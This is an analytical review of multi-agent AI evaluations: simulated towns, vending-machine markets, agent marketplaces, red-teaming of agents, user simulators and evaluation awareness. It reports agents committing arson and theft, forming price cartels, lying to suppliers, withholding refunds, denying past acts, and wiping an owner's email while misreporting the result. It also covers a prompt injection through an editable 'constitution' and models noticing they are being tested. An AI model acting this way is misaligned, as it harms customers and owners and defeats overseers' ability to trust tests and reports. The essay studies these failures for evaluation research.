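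One episode in the mixed world closely resembles the order for the lamps. The surviving agents passed a proposal to create a new resident called Lux, and the town hall marked it as implemented. Lux never appeared, but the survivors spent several days preparing for the arrival, passed a welcome protocol and published a letter to their new neighbour. The whole town acted on a wrong status in an official record, although any agent could have noticed that Lux wasn't on the list of residents.

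### Did the company of other models change behaviour?

Akkil and colleagues compared how often each model broke the rules among copies of itself and in the mixed world. The figures are violations as a share of all actions.

| Model | Among copies | In the mixed world |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% |

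In normative drift, an agent's conduct moves towards the norms of the agents around it. If agents do drift this way, a firm can't rely on a safety test of one model when its agent will work alongside other companies' agents.

The increase for Claude, which received most of the attention, comes from three acts by one agent. Flora, which ran on Gemini in this world, had set many buildings on fire, including the shared library and the home of Kade, a Claude agent. On the tenth day, Kade threatened Flora and then stole from it twice. Kade committed no other violations in 4,122 actions, and the second Claude agent committed none.

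In the Claude-only world, Kade had committed no violations in 1,826 actions. At a rate of three in 4,122, about 1.3 would be expected. If Kade had been equally likely to break rules in both worlds, it would still have had a clean record in the Claude-only world more than a quarter of the time (e^−1.33 ≈ 0.26). The three acts also belonged to one dispute, which makes the difference even less informative. The episode shows that this model can retaliate when another agent burns its home, but it is weak evidence that Claude learned bad norms from its neighbours.

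Deception showed the opposite pattern. Claude agents told the most confirmed lies when they lived among copies of themselves, but the researchers confirmed none by the two Claude agents in the mixed world. There were so few separate incidents that this difference could also easily be due to chance.

Grok's rate changed much more, falling by about nine-tenths, from roughly one action in 22 to one in 230. But in the mixed world Grok controlled only three of the ten roles, and one of those three agents, Blackbox, committed nine of their ten violations. Comparing the same three roles in both worlds, using only the first four days, would be fairer, and the published logs should make this possible.

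The proposed explanation is also very flexible. Akkil and colleagues attribute Grok's improvement to a law-abiding majority, but when they discuss the Claude agents, they describe the same town as having a majority that often broke the rules. In fact, two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 violations, and no other agent committed more than nine. If the same neighbours can explain both better and worse behaviour, the theory can be tested only against predictions made in advance.

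### How much one run of each world can show

Akkil and colleagues ran each world several times and say that its general character stayed the same. They published detailed results from only one representative run per world, without giving the number of runs or the range of outcomes. They acknowledge that these results don't support statistical claims about which model is better. The thousands of actions in a run can't be counted as independent samples, because the agents keep reacting to each other. If Blackbox had walked to the library on the first evening, much of what followed might have been different.

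The setting also made crime unusually easy. Akkil and colleagues gave agents separate tools for punching, theft and arson to create moral dilemmas. The instructions called violence criminal but also listed punching and threatening people as ways to restore "influence", one of the needs each agent had to maintain. The conflict mediator's role was to manufacture conflict, through physical confrontation if necessary. The arson tool's description reserved it for characters "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". A model that burned down a building may have been playing its role as it understood it.

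The differences between models are still meaningful, since Claude received the same instructions and committed no crimes. They may reflect how each model resolves a conflict between a role and a rule, which also matters in an office. But a company can't use them to predict how often its purchasing agent will steal, because few accounting systems offer theft as a ready-made action.

In the mixed world, crimes rose quickly and then levelled off. According to the announcement, this happened when seven of the ten agents died. The deaths are a simple explanation here too, though the paper suggests that its agents may have developed some restraint.

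Akkil and colleagues also suggest that the first week could predict the outcome of a long deployment, since the worlds had clearly diverged by then. But two of the five worlds went extinct during that week, so their early data already included the outcome. The other three survived that week, but nobody has yet tried to predict a new run from its opening days.

Emergence AI, the company behind the project, sells agent systems and so has a commercial interest in the subject. *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest* (Angelo, 2026) describes it as an enterprise AI startup. In its announcement, the company concludes that formally verified safety architectures must become a foundation of autonomous AI. That position is reasonable, but the experiment didn't test such an architecture. The company's motives matter less than its decision to publish its prompts and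 logs, which outsiders can use to check the analysis.

The models were also cheap versions, chosen because running ten agents for 15 days takes a lot of computing. The Grok agents used a variant that doesn't reason before it acts. Results from competitions between stronger models suggest that they behave quite differently, though not always better.

### Price agreements in Vending-Bench Arena

Vending-Bench Arena puts several agents' vending machines at the same location. Each agent runs its business as in the single-agent test, but it can also email its rivals, trade with them and send them money. This lets agents cooperate but also gives them a strong incentive to cheat.

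In July 2026 Andon Labs ran Claude Opus 5 against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The business magazine Inc. Russia reports that the agents knew their rivals were AI systems but couldn't tell which model was which, because they all had human names. They could complain to a management address that acknowledged every message but never intervened.

GPT-5.6 Sol proposed the first price agreement, that nobody sell drinks for less than $2.15 a bottle, when a bottle cost $1.50 wholesale. The others agreed, and Sol immediately lowered its own price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. When Opus matched the new price the next day, Sol asked management to fine or disqualify Opus for breaking the agreement.

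Such agreements are fragile because an agent can profit by breaking them. Suppose two machines together sell 100 bottles a day, and customers always choose the cheaper one. If both charge $2.15, each sells 50 bottles and earns 50 × $0.65 = $32.50. An agent that cuts its price by one cent sells all 100 and earns 100 × $0.64 = $64. When its rival matches the cut, each earns $32. The agent that cut first nearly doubles its profit until its rival responds, and then earns only 50 cents a day less than it did under the agreement.

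Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games, according to Andon Labs. Opus broke 11 truces, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports these counts and adds that Opus at one point recognised that price-fixing could violate US competition law, but later moved towards similar arrangements.

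An agent that breaks a price agreement deceives its rival, but it also gives customers a lower price. Agreements that last harm customers the most. Because a broken agreement isn't a simple measure of harm, evaluators should record how long each agreement held and what customers paid, as well as who broke it.

Opus 5 also became a wholesaler. It offered its rivals discounts for charging the retail prices it wanted and threatened a price war if they refused. When negotiating with suppliers, it invented lower quotes from competitors, much as Opus 5.5 later did when it ran a business alone.

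Customers who deserved refunds rarely got them. Over six games, Opus 5 paid out $8.54, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655, or about $109 per game. In one game, Opus reasoned that ignoring customers' emails would save money and tokens, since it could see no clear penalty. The Japanese site TechFeed gives final balances of about $7,400 for Sol, $7,000 for Opus and $3,200 for Kimi. Sol won even though its refunds equaled roughly 1.5% of its final balance, and Opus gained very little from refusing them.

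Some press reports give the wrong score for this competition. TechRepublic, for example, says Opus 5 earned a record $11,182 while competing against other agents. Andon Labs' leaderboard lists that figure as Opus 5's single-agent average. The mistake makes misconduct towards rivals look far more profitable than it was.

### Cartels across successive models

Willingness to collude has risen and fallen across successive Claude models. Futurism reported that in early 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. The model also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and, several simulated months later, denied having done so. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 still joined cartels, but less often than earlier models.

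Claude Fable 5 reversed that improvement. It played five Arena games against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that it was the only model to propose fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted some of its proposals, while GPT-5.5 accepted none. In one game, Fable 5 ruled out price-fixing as unethical and illegal but later considered an agreement that could pass as "market stabilization".

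In other business simulations that Andon Labs uses internally, Fable 5 formed cartels in nine of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in four of 12. If the two models were equally prone to forming cartels, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more opportunities to form cartels. But the share of its emails that were about coordination was also more than twice Opus 4.8's.

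By September 2026, the newest Opus model, Opus 5.5, had stopped colluding. In four games against GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7, it considered and rejected collusion about thirty times, and Andon Labs found no case in which it took part. It still lied to suppliers and refused refunds. Replacing a model with its successor could therefore remove one kind of misconduct and leave another, so a firm that does this needs to repeat the whole test.

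The rivals changed from one competition to the next, which makes these comparisons less certain. Whether a model accepts an invitation to a cartel depends partly on whether a rival sends one. GPT-5.5 might also have behaved differently against Opus 5 than against Fable 5. The agents knew that they were in a simulation, which may have made them less careful about the law. Management never acted on complaints, so the results show how agents behave in a market without enforcement. It would be useful to repeat the test with a fine for the first cartel and count how many more the agents form.

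### When the first offer wins

In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft Research built a simulated market in which agents represent both customers and businesses. A customer's agent looks for something specific, such as a restaurant that serves certain dishes, and contacts businesses that might have it. The businesses' agents reply with offers, and the customer's agent chooses one and pays. Some experiments had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

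The researchers measured the value customers received minus the price they paid. Leading models came close to the best possible outcome when the search function returned ideal results, but they did much worse with realistic search and in larger markets.

All the models strongly favoured the first offer they received. Responding quickly gave a business an advantage 10 to 30 times as large as offering better quality. The customer's agent often accepted an offer before others arrived, without comparing them as its user would expect.

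This is an interaction failure even if every business is honest. The same agent might choose the best offer every time if an evaluator showed it all the offers at once. The weakness appears only when offers arrive one after another, in an order determined by the businesses' agents. This weakness would also change the market over time, because businesses would have more reason to invest in speed than in quality. A tester could separate a preference for the first offer from a failure to wait by delivering the same offers simultaneously and varying their order on the list.

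Some businesses in the experiments tried to manipulate customers' agents, with methods ranging from false claims of popularity to prompt injection, where a message contains instructions that the receiving model may follow as if they were its own. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted these attacks, but prompt injection could divert weaker models' payments to the manipulative business. All of these models are now old, so the same market would have to be rerun to find out whether current agents still rush to accept offers.

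### Agents of Chaos

In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave agents lasting memories, real email accounts, access to the chat service Discord, and command lines for running programs. Twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents for two weeks. Some made ordinary requests and others tried to make the agents misbehave. The paper describes 11 cases in detail.

In one case, someone other than an agent's owner asked the agent to keep a secret and then to delete the email containing it. The agent had no tool for deleting a single message, so it reset its entire local email setup, leaving its owner without a working email system. It reported that the secret was gone, but the message was still on the email provider's server.

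Another researcher persuaded an agent to adopt a "constitution" stored in an online document that the researcher could edit. The agent saved a link to the document in its memory. The researcher later added invented holidays with instructions that included trying to shut down other agents. The agent followed some of these instructions and shared the document with another agent. After one conversation, an outsider could keep influencing the agent by editing the document, and could also influence agents they had never contacted.

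Two agents also kept replying to each other for more than a week after researchers set them up to relay messages. Neither agent had a rule for ending the exchange. Each reply was a reasonable response to the one before, so testing a single reply would not have revealed the problem.

Because these cases involved real software, they are more convincing than a simulated town as evidence that such failures can happen, but they don't show how often. The researchers looked for weaknesses and selected cases to describe, and the study has no fixed set of attempts from which to calculate a rate. It also didn't test the same agent on the same request without other agents present. In several cases a person caused the failure and a second agent only spread it.

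### The same agent alone, among copies and in a mixed group

To find out whether other agents cause a failure, an evaluator has to test an agent alone, then with copies of itself, then with agents based on other models. The agent's role, tools, instructions and resources should stay the same. Differences in the results suggest where the failure comes from.

| Alone | Among copies | In a mixed group | Likely source of the failure |
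|---|---|---|---|
| fails | fails | fails | the agent itself |
| passes | fails | fails | working with other agents of any kind |
| passes | fails | passes | a weakness that copies share or a conflict they escalate |
| passes | passes | fails | the particular partners |

An evaluator can test an agent alone by replacing the other agents with a script that sends correct messages at fixed times and never reacts to what the agent does. With no colleagues at all, the agent couldn't misread a message or steal from anybody. In the example of the lamps, the purchasing agent would receive an order with a clear note that nobody had bought the goods. If it buys them in this test but not when the other agents are running, the handover is at fault.

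For the mixed setting, it is best to keep the agent under study the same and change only its partners. For instance, Kade could run on Claude in every test, with nine Claude neighbours in one set of runs and nine Gemini neighbours in another. Each setting needs many complete runs, because ten agents in one town share one history and so aren't ten independent observations.

None of the four studies made the full comparison. Emergence World compared groups of agents that all ran on the same model with a group that mixed models. Its announcement describes Claude agents as peaceful "in isolation", but each lived with nine other Claude agents, and nobody tested one alone. The design also tied each model to certain roles in the mixed world. Akkil and colleagues cite the agent Kade as evidence that the model matters more than the role. Kade broke the rules in 0.07% of its actions when it ran on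 Claude and in 3.6% when it ran on Grok. But the Claude version lived in the mixed world and the Grok version lived among other Grok agents, so Kade's neighbours changed as well as its model.

*Magentic Marketplace* varied the models and the search conditions. This helps explain the agents' poor choices, but it doesn't separate the effect of interacting with copies of the same model from the effect of interacting with a mix of models. *Agents of Chaos* had no control group.

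Andon Labs compared agents running alone with agents in a mixed group. In September 2026, GPT-6 Sol averaged $10,530 in the Arena, 27% less than it earned alone. Grok 4.7 averaged $7,930, 25% less, and Opus 5.5 averaged $8,094, 12% less. Some loss is inevitable when three machines compete for the same customers. Opus 5.5's smaller loss could mean that it handles competition better, but it could also be luck, since there were only six runs alone and four games together.

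The comparison is more informative about conduct. All three models also lied to suppliers when they had no rivals, so competition can't be the cause of the lying. Price-fixing can't be tested without rivals, because it takes more than one agent. Only a contest between copies of Opus 5 could show whether it colludes with anybody or mainly responds to partners like GPT-5.6 Sol, which proposed the first agreement and then broke it.

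Copies of the same model might collude more easily, since they are likely to reason the same way and predict each other's moves. They might also all cheat at the same moment. Andon Labs could test for both fairly cheaply with some models. For example, a game between three copies of GPT-6 Sol would cost a little over $300 in fees if each agent used about as many tokens as it did alone.

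## Simulated customers and colleagues

Most of these testbeds use language models to simulate people, such as the suppliers in Vending-Bench and the 17 colleagues in TheAgentCompany. An agent may therefore pass a test because the simulated people were easier to deal with than real ones, or fail because they did something no real person would do.

### How a user simulator works

A user simulator works from written instructions that describe a person and what that person wants and knows. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from τ-bench, the customer-service test with airline and retail tasks. A customer wants to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches, and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If the shop has no suitable keyboard, the customer wants to exchange only the thermostat. The agent can't see these instructions, so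 it learns about the fallback only if the customer mentions it.

At each turn, the simulator reads its instructions and the conversation so far, then writes the person's next message. The agent answers or uses a tool. This repeats until the simulator ends the conversation, which in τ-bench it does once it has achieved the goal in its instructions. Chen (2026) points out in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* that such a customer can never decide it no longer wants the exchange.

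Testbeds depend on simulators because people are expensive, slow and hard to standardise. A simulated year in Vending-Bench 2 takes thousands of messages, and few research groups could pay people to play the suppliers and customers in every run.

Many interaction failures occur only if the person dealing with the agent behaves in a certain way. An agent is more likely to misunderstand a vague reply. An impatient customer may leave in the middle of a refund. Other tests check whether the agent tries to get around a manager's refusal or gives a manipulative outsider something it shouldn't. A simulated person who is clear and patient and agrees to everything can't provoke most of these failures.

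### When people played the customer

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced τ-bench's user simulator with 451 paid participants, who together covered all 165 tasks three times with an agent running on GPT-5.2. The researchers then had 31 language models play the same customers with the same agent.

In one task, a customer called Daiki Johnson wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name, a ZIP code and the order number, the human participant playing the customer typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273". The agent couldn't find the account and asked again. Later it asked which order the customer meant, and the participant wasn't sure. The return took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, gave the name and ZIP code in full sentences and said it didn't remember the order number. The agent found the order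 immediately. GPT-4o then confirmed the item, the order and the refund method in one message, and finished in three turns.

Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29% of the human participants' messages. People were also more likely to object when something went wrong. In an airline task, a participant repeatedly told the agent that it had the wrong reservation. GPT-4o apologised and told the agent to add three bags to a reservation that the agent had just said was for a different trip. If a simulator approves a doubtful change, the test may never show how the agent handles an objection.

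The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and 77.8% with the most favourable simulator. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models than with people.

To measure how closely each simulator resembled people, Zhou and colleagues averaged six scores in a User-Sim Index:

USI = (D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + Eval + (1 − ECE) × 100) / 6

D1 to D4 cover communication style, how much information the customer gives at once, clarification, and reactions to errors. Each is an average of simple measures such as the share of polite messages. If a measure is M for the simulator and H for people, its score is 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H). GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3%, which gives GPT-4o a score of about 48 on that measure. Eval measures how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's ratings. ECE, the expected calibration error,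 is the average gap between the agent's success rates with the simulator and with people, across groups of tasks of similar difficulty.

Groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. It did well on reactions to errors (87.6) and badly on communication style (45.1). Reactions probably matter more for a safety test, but the reaction score is approximate because it counts words that suggest frustration or a change of plan anywhere in the conversation, not only after the agent makes a mistake.

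Stronger models weren't consistently better at playing customers. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7. Claude Opus 4, at 59.2, did slightly worse than the small Claude 3 Haiku. OpenAI's models, however, generally improved, from 62.1 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 73.5 for GPT-5.1. A plausible explanation, which Chen also proposes, is that developers train models to be helpful and engaged, so the models play unusually helpful and engaged customers, but none of this evidence tests that directly. Four models trained specifically to imitate people scored between 46.9 and 67.2, apparently because they had trouble following the task. One sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent.

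Simulators also rated the agent too generously. GPT-5.1 rated it as much more human-like than the participants did, and gave higher ratings for willingness to use it again. The participants also disagreed with τ-bench's automatic score, judging the task a success in 70.6% of the conversations it had marked as failures. Neither measure is always right, since customers can't see the shop's database, which doesn't record whether they were satisfied.

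### Which customers the simulators resemble least

Seshadri and colleagues studied a narrower set of tasks with a wider range of people. They used GPT-4o as the agent throughout. On τ-bench's 115 retail tasks, the agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. The choice of model to play the customer, which many benchmark reports barely mention, therefore changed the success rate by almost nine points.

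The researchers then recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to complete 18 of the tasks. The American participants were white speakers of Standard American English or Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The table shows the results for people aged 18 to 34, the only age group recruited in all four countries. The error is the average gap between the agent's success rates with simulated and real customers, in percentage points.

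| Participants aged 18–34 | Simulator's error | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| India | 18.9 | 46.2% |
| US, AAVE | 18.9 | 41.0% |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7% |
| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5% |
| US, Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2% |

The simulator represented AAVE speakers and Indian participants worst. Among Americans of all ages, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with AAVE speakers. This gap remained after the researchers accounted for age, education and experience with AI. The differences in success between countries could be due to chance.

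The size of the errors is less certain than the ranking. Seshadri and colleagues grouped the tasks by how often the agent succeeded in five simulated runs, and used those same runs to calculate the simulated success rate. In the hardest group, the agent never succeeded with the simulator but succeeded 30.8% of the time with Americans. An agent that normally completes a task 30% of the time has a 17% chance of failing it five times in a row (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17), so some of the gap would probably have appeared even if the researchers had compared the original runs with new runs of the same simulator. This affects every group of participants in much the same way, so it doesn't explain the differences between them.

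Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people to assign responsibility for the failures. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers, but for only 24.5% of those with people. In 62.2% of the failures with people, the person was solely responsible, usually because they misunderstood something or carried out only part of the task. Companies can't limit their customers to people who avoid such mistakes, so they need agents that notice when a request is incomplete. But the experiment itself may have caused some of these mistakes. Participants can make the agent fail by forgetting part of the instructions they were given, while real customers usually know what they want. Success rates with paid participants may therefore underestimate success with real customers.

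### Talking like a customer and deciding like one

Paid participants can't show how people decide whether to buy something, because researchers have already told them what to want. Chen instead studied a Chinese matchmaking service whose AI sales agent talks to real customers, most of them parents looking for a partner for an adult child. Of the 2,790 conversations in the data, 793 led to a payment.

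Chen stopped each sampled conversation at up to three points and had the simulator write the next message, given the conversation so far and the customer's profile. Another model rated the real and simulated messages on the same scale of resisting (0), exploring (1), engaging (2), considering (3) and deciding (4). This method compares single replies, so small differences can't build up over a whole conversation.

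In 374 conversations, the simulator's average error was 0.09 stages for customers who later paid. For those who never paid, it placed them 0.40 stages too close to buying. These customers resisted in 25.1% of their real messages, but their simulated versions resisted in only 13.5%. The simulated customers were considering a purchase in 40.1% of their messages, compared with 21.9% for the real ones. For example, where one parent wrote that they were busy, the simulated parent asked about the price. The error was largest after a sales pitch, when 45.3% of real customers and 75.2% of simulated ones seemed to be considering the offer. A developer who tested only with this simulator could conclude that sales pressure works much better than it does.

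The simulator also matched real buyers less closely than the average suggests. The simulated buyer was considering a purchase in 46.6% of its messages to the agent, compared with 33.7% for real buyers. Errors in the opposite direction kept the average close to zero.

Chen then told the simulator that it could be uninterested, impatient or unresponsive. Its error fell to 0.10 stages for customers who never paid, but it became too reluctant when simulating customers who did pay, by 0.19 stages. Chen concludes that the instruction only moved the error from one group to the other, because the simulator still can't identify which customers should lose interest.

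That conclusion is too strong, because even a perfect simulator would produce this pattern. Suppose half of the customers are about to lose interest and the other half will buy, but nothing they have written so far distinguishes them. A perfect simulator, which has only the conversation to go on, would resist half of the time. It would therefore resist less often than the customers who leave and more often than those who buy. When Chen's two groups are weighted by their actual shares of the customers, the new instruction reduces the average error from about 0.31 stages to 0.02. The instruction may therefore have corrected most of the average bias in single replies.

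A simulated customer without a fixed intention would be less useful in a full conversation, because it might refuse in one message and bargain in the next. An evaluator could give each customer a hidden level of interest that changes during the conversation. Chen suggests a similar remedy.

### How far the repairs go

Prompting simulated users to behave more like people has had mixed results. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and object to mistakes. Across 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human participants' 11%. But the share expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the participants' 6%. Overall similarity to human users, as measured by the User-Sim Index, fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

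When Seshadri and colleagues limited the simulator's polite phrases, its error fell for AAVE speakers and for Indian and Kenyan participants, but rose for Nigerian participants and speakers of Standard American English. In another test, they gave the simulator an Indian, Kenyan or Nigerian name and a home city. The error fell by 7.9 points for Indian participants and rose by 8.6 for Kenyan participants. Neither change reduced the error for every group, so an evaluator has to check the effect on each one.

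Another approach is to copy the way real people write. *RealUserSim* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) built 7,275 profiles from people's conversations with GPT-4o. Each profile contains up to 15 instructions, such as to write in lowercase or leave out punctuation, with examples from that person's messages. GPT-4o judged whether simulated conversations matched the real ones in five respects. The average match rate rose from 24.2% without profiles to 45.3% with them.

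The starting figure makes the simulator look better than it was, because it almost always matched the person's technical knowledge. The average on the other four measures (personality, writing style, information sharing and pacing) rose from about 7% to 33%, a large improvement, but about two-thirds of the comparisons still failed. The people behind the profiles had chosen to use a chatbot and were mostly young, so they may not resemble customers with a complaint.

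When the researchers used these profiles in τ-bench, the agent's success rate fell by an average of 3.2 points on airline tasks and 3.5 points on retail tasks. The change ranged from a 15.5-point fall to a 7.3-point rise, depending on which model played the customer. The researchers didn't have people complete the tasks for comparison, so the lower scores aren't necessarily more accurate. The individual failures are more informative. In one side-effect failure, a terse simulated customer left out details of a request, and the agent cancelled four reservations instead of two. The agent had avoided this error when the simulated customer was talkative.

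Google's project is the best test of whether a simulator can react to an agent it hasn't encountered before. *ConvApparel* (Meshi and Goldman, 2026) describes more than 4,000 conversations in which paid participants shopped for clothes. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a helpful agent or to one designed to misunderstand requests and return poor results. They then built three simulators. One had only written instructions, another also received similar human conversations as examples, and the third was a model trained on the human conversations.

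To test whether the simulators could adapt, the researchers let them learn only from conversations with the helpful agent and then paired them with the bad one. The simulator with only instructions remained unnaturally polite and patient. The other two expressed noticeably more frustration and rejected more suggestions, as people had. But a classifier could still identify nearly all the simulated conversations, partly from their perfect grammar and regular turn-taking. Perfect grammar may not matter much if the simulator objects and gives up at the right moments, but nobody yet knows how realistic a simulator must be for a test to be useful.

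### A simulated company over a year

In a test that lasts months, conversations need to be consistent with earlier events as well as realistic. A colleague who promises a report in March should remember the promise in April, and a budget change should affect the projects the budget pays for. In *Can LLM Agents Sustain Long-Horizon Organizational Dynamics?*, Zhu, Yue and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with TaskWeave, a scaffold that simulated a year in a software company with 15 agents in three departments.

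TaskWeave divides the company's annual goals into quarterly, monthly and weekly plans. At each level, it writes a plan, assigns tasks to suitable roles, summarises the results and revises the plan. A shared record stores finished work, along with who produced it and which earlier results it used. Before starting a task, an agent retrieves the results that the task depends on.

The company stayed fairly coherent with some models. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the agents completed 81.9% of the items in their monthly plans on time and 92.7% eventually. Weekly plans were easier, with 87.3% of items completed on time and 98.6% eventually. GLM-4-Flash eventually completed only 68.2% of its weekly items, and neither it nor Llama 3.1 70B produced monthly plans structured well enough to score. Weaker models also gave too much work to a few roles and neglected others. All of these models are old, so current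 ones would probably do better.

These figures measure whether the company followed its own plans. Another language model turned each plan into a checklist and used summaries of the work to decide which items were complete. This is weak evidence that the work was finished, because agents often report success after making a mistake. The researchers also designed the ideal division of work themselves and didn't compare the simulated year with the records of a real company. TaskWeave supports the claim that agents can keep a consistent organisational history, but it doesn't show that their company behaves like a real one.

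A simulated company could be too coherent. Real staff forget promises, keep outdated spreadsheets and agree on exceptions in the corridor. A new agent has to cope with all of this, and a simulation in which every result has a clear source may never test whether it can.

### Hidden and invented failures

The people in these comparisons were customers, or played customers, in airline service, retail, clothes shopping or matchmaking, except for the chatbot users in *RealUserSim*. The comparisons are good evidence that an overly cooperative simulator hides an agent's trouble with short answers, missing details and objections. In sales, it can also hide an agent's tendency to keep pressing people who have lost interest.

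The same problems probably affect simulated colleagues, though this is an inference. If simulated colleagues always reply, the test won't reveal that an agent treats silence as approval. Nor can it show whether the agent respects a refusal if the simulated manager accepts every explanation. Real colleagues might also be more patient than customers at first, since they have to keep working with the agent, and then stop reading its messages after a few weeks, but none of these studies measured that change.

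Manipulation is harder to judge with simulated customers. People have talked agents that run real shops into bad decisions, and they could change tactics whenever one failed. A cooperative model playing a customer may give up too early, even when its instructions tell it to persist. In one *RealUserSim* conversation, the simulated customer was supposed to demand a refund five times and refuse to cancel the booking, but it agreed to cancel on the agent's first attempt.

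τ-bench counted that conversation as a failure by the agent, although the simulator had caused it by ignoring its instructions. Exaggerated acting can also create failures. When the instructions described a customer as extremely distraught, Llama 3 70B wrote stage directions about sobbing, while GPT-4o simply said it was upset. Removing such descriptions of mood and manner raised the agent's success rate on retail tasks with all six simulators, by as much as 16.7 points. In a simulated office, a colleague who invents a fact could similarly make a careful agent look careless, as nearly happened when a colleague in TheAgentCompany gave the wrong department for a member of staff.

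Reading the failed conversations and repeating them with several simulators would catch many invented failures. It wouldn't reveal hidden ones, because different models tend to be cooperative in similar ways. To find those, an evaluator needs records of real people. *When AI plays the customer* (Hindustan Times, 2026), an opinion article, proposes checking whether simulated customers give up as often as real ones, react to the agent in the same way, and favour the same version of an agent. A simulator that passes only the last check can help a firm choose between two agents, but the firm can't use it to estimate how often either will fail. For an agent that will work with staff, the closest equivalent to customer records would be the firm's old emails and chats, including unanswered messages.

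## Agents that recognise a simulation

According to the website Claude World, Claude Opus 4.6 planned in "in-game time" while running its simulated vending machine, and referred to the notice that ended the year as "the simulation". An agent that recognises a simulation may treat its suppliers and customers better than it would treat real ones because it suspects that it is being graded, or worse because it thinks nobody can get hurt. Either way, the test becomes a poor guide to what the agent would do in a real company.

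### What gives a test away

Simulated companies differ from real ones in ways an agent can notice. Time is compressed, so a delivery due in three days arrives a few messages later. The records are often too tidy, without the duplicate customers and abandoned spreadsheets of a firm that has traded for ten years. Many people and firms have invented names that appear nowhere else. Actions also lack their usual consequences. For example, an agent in Vending-Bench Arena could discover after a few complaints that management never acted on them. The longer a run lasts, the more chances the agent has to notice these differences.

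Researchers know less about which of these cues matter most. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real use. The model relied largely on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Unrealistic images may matter less. In *SayDo* (2026), language models controlled simulated robots using camera images that didn't look like photographs, yet the models rarely remarked that their surroundings were simulated.

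### Asking, reading and looking inside

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) traces the term "evaluation awareness" to Needham and colleagues, who observed the phenomenon in openly available models in 2025. Researchers now measure it by asking a model, reading its reasoning or examining its internal activity.

Williams and colleagues used the first two methods. They gave complete transcripts to a fresh copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from a test. A fresh copy is better than the working agent because asking the agent could make it suspicious. They also had a model search the working agent's written reasoning for statements that it was being tested for alignment, meaning whether a model acts as its developers and users intend. In a separate search, they checked for "metagaming", a broader category that covers any reasoning about grading or oversight.

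| Material | Identified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning shows metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Tests for scheming (covert misconduct) | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| SWE-Bench, a coding benchmark | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

When asked, GPT-5.2 could identify almost every scheming test, but it mentioned an alignment test in its reasoning in only about a quarter of them. In the other runs, it may not have recognised the test, or it may have done so without writing it down. Asking a model therefore shows whether it can recognise a test but not how often it does so while working, and its written reasoning gives only an incomplete count of that.

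Reading transcripts for signs of awareness also produces false alarms. *Propensity Inference* (2026) used GPT-5 for the search, and people who checked the results found that every positive for models other than Claude was wrong or ambiguous. Some transcripts also contain little of the model's reasoning. *SayDo* found no sign of awareness in Claude Fable 5.2 but had only summaries of its reasoning, and OpenAI's models returned their reasoning too rarely to judge whether they were aware.

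Researchers train a probe, a simple formula that uses the numbers inside a model to predict whether a prompt comes from a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* did this for six models. In each, the best probe scored above 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The models therefore represent some difference between test prompts and other prompts, but this might be a belief about being tested or something simpler, such as the style of the prompts.

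These problems matter more as models improve. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes an evaluation by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. GPT-6 Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. At GPT-6 Astra's highest setting, the figure was 50.6%. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misconduct it observed weren't substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

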